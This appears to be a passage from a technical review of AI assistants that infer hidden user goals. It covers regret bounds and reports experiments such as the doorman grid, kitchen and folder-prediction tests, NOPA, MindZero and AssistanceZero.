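If the person and the assistant share a code, the person can use a short series of actions to tell the assistant its new strategy. The assistant then doesn't have to experiment, and the loss falls to about √T, where T is the number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, that is 100 instead of 1,000, before multiplying each by factors that depend on the number of actions. No method can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, but it isn't known whether a pair could reach that rate without agreeing on a code first.

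These results require the sequence of preferences to be fixed before the first round. If an adversary can choose each preference after studying how the pair has played, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Suppose there are three preferences, each with its own correct response that earns 1, and the person has two signals. The person and the assistant may randomize, but only independently. For each signal, the assistant can give at most one response more than half the time, so at least one of the three preferences gets its correct response no more than half the time, whichever signal the person sends. The adversary picks that preference in each round, and the pair earns at most T/2 on average. In hindsight, a fixed pair of strategies that ignored the rarest preference would have earned at least 2T/3, so the regret is at least T/6.

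This calculation uses the full benchmark, with α = 1. If regret is measured against 63 per cent of the benchmark instead, the same argument no longer implies any regret with three or four preferences, since 0.63 · (2/3) and 0.63 · (3/4) are both below 1/2. With five preferences and four signals, the target is 0.506 per round, just above 1/2, so regret again grows in proportion to T, though slowly.

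Real users' needs depend on the help they have received. Someone whose assistant handles simple requests well may start bringing it harder ones. The worst case is probably too pessimistic for such a user, who isn't trying to defeat the assistant, but the guarantees for preferences fixed in advance don't apply either. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also leave open the case of long interactions where the preference stays the same, which is the version of their problem closest to a hidden-goal MDP.

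## What tests with users and data have shown

The guarantees for greedy help assume that people accept every useful offer and never make a mistake. Fern and colleagues tested their assistants on twelve computer science graduate students, who played two small games in a single session and were free to turn down useful offers and make mistakes. They also ran an assistant on records of real file use.

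### Opening doors for twelve students

The first game was the doorman grid, with some of its squares blocked. In each trial, a student started in the centre, saw a goal on the screen and tried to reach it. The assistant opened a door after each of the student's actions, and every door shut again after one step. The measure of effort was the number of doors the students had to open themselves.

The assistant also needed a model of how students behave. Because it had no data on them at first, it assumed that people are nearly rational, so that an action becomes exponentially more likely as its value for the goal rises. This assumption counted as a fixed number of imaginary observations, and the assistant added real ones after each trial. Suppose there are ten imaginary observations for a given square and goal, five of students going north and five of them going east. If a student with that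 goal then goes east from that square five times out of five, the estimated probability of going east rises from 1/2 to (5 + 5)/(10 + 5), or 2/3.

The two assistants tested both approximated Q_MDP, the rule that averages an action's value over the possible goals. One used fixed values for a standard user. The other used its latest model of the student to simulate opening a door and then leaving the student to finish alone. In this game, an open door saves one action if the student uses it and nothing otherwise, so both assistants come close to the greedy rule with the exact posterior.

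The simulating assistant saved 55 per cent of the students' actions, cutting the total from 750 to 339. The other saved 51 per cent. Both figures have a margin of about five points, so the test doesn't show which assistant was better.

Fern and colleagues put an omniscient assistant's savings at 78 per cent. The figure can't reach 100 because the student always had to open the first door without help. If that door accounts for the missing 22 per cent, a typical trip took about four and a half doors. On that assumption, the greedy assistants left the students about two doors to open, where the omniscient one would have left one, so their regret was roughly one door per trip. When Fern and colleagues excluded the first door, the greedy assistants saved 65 per cent, and an omniscient assistant would have saved 100 per cent.

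They also give a figure of 25 per cent for an assistant that opens doors at random. This seems to be just the one-in-four chance of picking a given door, and isn't quite comparable with the 78 per cent. If the student opens the first door and will accept only one of the four doors after that, random help saves about 20 per cent. If two doors are acceptable at every step, it saves about 39 per cent. The greedy assistants beat both figures, but the second by less.

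Some students always took the same route to a goal whatever the assistant did, while others went through whichever useful door was open. Savings stayed at about 50 per cent even for students who took detours, and students said in a survey afterwards that they liked this tolerance of detours. The tolerance depends on modelling the user as nearly rational, so that a wrong turn doesn't rule a goal out.

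### Cooking with help that the user can't ignore

In the second game, the same number of students prepared dishes from eight recipes. Two shelves held three ingredients each, and only one shelf door could be open at a time. The ingredients had to be mixed in the bowl before heating. The assistant could open doors, fetch ingredients, mix, heat and bake, and it could take several of these actions in a row before giving the student a turn.

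The kitchen isn't a helper-action MDP, because a student can't ignore an ingredient the assistant has already fetched or a bowl it has already heated. Fern and colleagues did prevent one kind of lasting harm by not letting the assistant pour ingredients into the bowl, since nobody can take them out again. The test therefore provides little evidence about assistants that can make irreversible mistakes.

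The assistant that simulated its actions saved 64 per cent of the students' actions, and the one that relied on Q_MDP values saved 54 per cent. The game had about 140,000 states, too many for either assistant to update its model of the user after each trial, so the difference doesn't come from better knowledge of the students. Fern and colleagues observed that the Q_MDP assistant tended to do nothing until one recipe was much more likely than the rest.

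This is probably because the two methods treat waiting differently. Under Q_MDP, a short wait seems to do little harm, as it did for the assistant with a report to send. The simulation assumes that the assistant helps once and the student does all the remaining work. This is too pessimistic, but it makes waiting seem harmful, which led to more help in the kitchen. Fern and colleagues don't report what an omniscient assistant would have saved here.

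### Looking further ahead

The twelve students could play only a limited number of games, so Fern and colleagues tested look-ahead search on simulated players that copied the students' recorded behaviour. When the search reached its maximum depth, it used the simulating assistant's estimates. The table shows the savings and the assistant's computing time per action.

| Search | Doorman: actions saved | Doorman: seconds | Kitchen: actions saved | Kitchen: seconds |
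|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 0.03 | 63.8% | 0.01 |
| Shallower, one sample per action | 58.8% | 0.10 | 62.8% | 0.05 |
| Shallower, two samples | 59.7% | 0.35 | 64.6% | 0.19 |
| Deeper, one sample | 60.0% | 0.38 | 62.6% | 0.17 |
| Deeper, two samples | 62.3% | 2.61 | 64.5% | 1.00 |

In the doorman grid, the most thorough search raised savings by eight percentage points. If the omniscient figure of 78 per cent also applies to the simulated players, this closed a third of the gap left by greedy help. But each action took 2.6 seconds, more than 80 times as long, and few people would wait that long for a door they could open themselves. The search also planned with the same model of behaviour that generated the players' moves, an advantage it wouldn't have with real people.

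In the kitchen, search made almost no difference. With only one sample per action, the savings were slightly lower than with no search, though these differences are small compared with the variation between trials.

### Revising folder suggestions after every click

The third test used 226 folders and 810 requests to open or save a file. Bao and colleagues had collected the requests with FolderPredictor. Unlike FolderPredictor, the new assistant updated its three suggestions after every click.

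To allow for new folders, which FolderPredictor could not suggest, Fern and colleagues mixed its probabilities with a flat prior. For each folder f,

P(f) = μ · P₀(f) + (1 − μ) · (1/226),

where P₀ is FolderPredictor's probability and μ is the share of past requests that went to a folder the user had already visited. If nine requests in ten have been of this kind, μ is 0.9 and a completely new folder has a probability of 1 in 2,260.

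The flat part of the prior shrinks as the user sticks more to old folders, and Fern and colleagues expected μ to approach 1 eventually. A μ near 1 suits a user with fixed habits but weakens the mixed prior's protection when the user needs a new folder. With the greedy rule, the cap on mispredictions for a new folder would rise from 7 under a flat prior to 11 at μ = 0.9 and 14 at μ = 0.99, and there would be no cap at μ = 1.

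The table gives the average number of clicks per request.

| Folders considered | One prediction | Revised after each click |
|---|---|---|
| Visited folders and those above them | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| All 226 folders | 1.32 | 1.23 |

Either change alone saved at most 0.05 clicks per request, but together they saved 0.14, or about 112 clicks over the 810 requests. The two changes probably help each other because a new folder rarely ranks in the top three of 226 at the start. Once the user has clicked into the right part of the tree, few enough candidates remain for the assistant to find the new folder, if its list includes new folders.

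The dialog opens at the first suggestion, so with an omniscient assistant the user would need no clicks. The average click counts in the table are therefore also regrets against that assistant, although Fern and colleagues don't describe them that way. Bao and colleagues had measured 2.6 clicks for the standard Windows dialog. FolderPredictor had removed almost half of that regret, and the revisions and the wider list of folders removed a tenth of what remained.

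The averages don't show how the distribution of clicks changed. In an earlier write-up of the folder test, Fern and colleagues reported that no request took more than six clicks with the new assistant, whereas some had with FolderPredictor. But FolderPredictor more often opened the right folder immediately, because it didn't have to spread its probabilities over folders the user had never visited. In the chain of eight folders, the new assistant also had slightly fewer direct hits but a better worst case.

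This test used a program instead of live users. The program replayed the recorded requests, accepted any suggestion that shortened its path, and otherwise took the shortest route by itself. A real person might miss a useful suggestion or tire of reading three new ones after every click.

None of the three tests used the coarsened posterior that the proof of the entropy limit relies on, and Fern and colleagues didn't compare the regret in any of them with the entropy of the goals. The results are evidence that short-sighted help can be useful, but they don't show whether regret in practice is close to H or H/2.

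### Household helpers with hundreds of possible goals

Later experiments use more goals and more realistic tasks, but few report how well the assistant would have done if it had known the goal. The brain-signal simulations by Kim and colleagues are an exception.

*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) tests a helper in a simulated apartment, where a person, or a program standing in for one, does a chore such as setting a table or loading a dishwasher. The 661 possible goals differ in which objects are needed, how many, and where they should go. The helper sees what the person does and can carry things while the person works.

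NOPA's helper keeps up to 20 candidate goals proposed by a neural network and predicts the person's next 15 steps under each. It drops a candidate if the person does something outside that candidate's prediction. When no candidates are left, the network proposes 20 more, so the helper can keep helping, unlike the greedy assistant, which would be unable to help if its list were empty.

It then looks for a useful step that many of the candidates share. Let p be the share of candidates that need the step, and suppose the person would take M actions to complete it and the helper would take K. With the weights from the tests, the value of helping is

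p · max(M − K, 0) − K,

minus a penalty for disturbing objects that may not belong to the task. If M is 30 and K is 10, the step is worth 6 when four fifths of the candidates need it, but −2 when only two fifths do, and the helper is then better off doing nothing. This is close in spirit to the greedy rule, which also adds up the goals that an action would suit. When the helper is sure that the person needs plates but not which table they are for, it hands the plates to the person.

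Puig and colleagues measured speedup, which is the number of steps the person needs alone divided by the number needed with help, minus 1. A helper that knew the goal reached 1.29, so chores took about 44 per cent of the steps they took without help. NOPA had the highest speedup of the helpers that didn't know the goal, but the paper shows its result only in a chart and doesn't give a number for the gap between it and the helper that knew the goal.

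That gap wouldn't be a clean measure of regret in any case, because the helper that knew the goal also used a simpler planner than NOPA. Ten people also tried the helpers in 40 trials, but none worked with a helper that knew the goal.

*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reused this household task to test small language models that infer goals. During training, a model lists several possible goals with a probability for each. It earns a higher reward when the goals are plausible in themselves and make the person's observed actions likely. The reward also increases with the entropy of the probabilities, which discourages the model from settling on one goal too early. The training needs no record of what the person actually wanted.

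The best version, built on a model with four billion parameters, produced a speedup of 19.1 per cent over 16 test episodes. A helper that pursued a random goal slowed the person down by about 2 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues made the model name only the most likely goal instead of several, the speedup fell by nearly half, to 10.3 per cent. Without the entropy term in training, it fell to 5.2 per cent.

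A helper that keeps changing its guess can do just as badly. In a simpler grid game, two large commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, gave no speedup because their predictions changed so often that the helper kept turning around and never picked anything up.

Zhang and colleagues also had twelve students do four household tasks each. The trained model gave a speedup of 19.7 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash gave 23.4 per cent, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Neither this test nor the simulations included a helper that knew the goal. NOPA's figure of 1.29 can't provide that comparison, because the set of chores was different and the apartments were only partly visible.

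### Building a house from a hidden plan

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, used far more possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft from a plan that the assistant can't see, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

A flat prior over that many plans has about 1,330 bits of entropy. Even if the rules about helper actions applied, a cap of 1,330 mispredictions would be useless, because the plans have room for at most 576 blocks. Real houses are far more regular than a flat prior assumes, with straight walls and symmetrical roofs, so the true entropy should be much lower. The assistant learns these regularities from example houses and estimates the probability of each type of block in each position. It then plans by searching through possible future actions.

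Working with a simulated builder, the assistant placed about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the builder's block actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper placed only 3 per cent. A standard reinforcement learning method did no better at first. Most of its early blocks were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing.

Sixteen people then built houses alone and with different helpers. They needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone, and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper. Its response to corrections impressed participants. If it had built several wrong blocks and the person broke one or two, it removed the others itself. Such a mistake loses more than one bonus, but the correction can prevent many later mistakes.

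The human expert couldn't see the plan either, so the difference in ratings measures skill rather than the loss from not knowing the plan. Laidlaw and colleagues report no assistant that knew the plan, but they trained programs that could see it as possible stand-ins for human builders. One of these, working alone, finished 97 per cent of a house in five minutes, while people finished 42 per cent in the same time. An assistant with the plan could therefore presumably have built most of the house, while the one without it built about a quarter.
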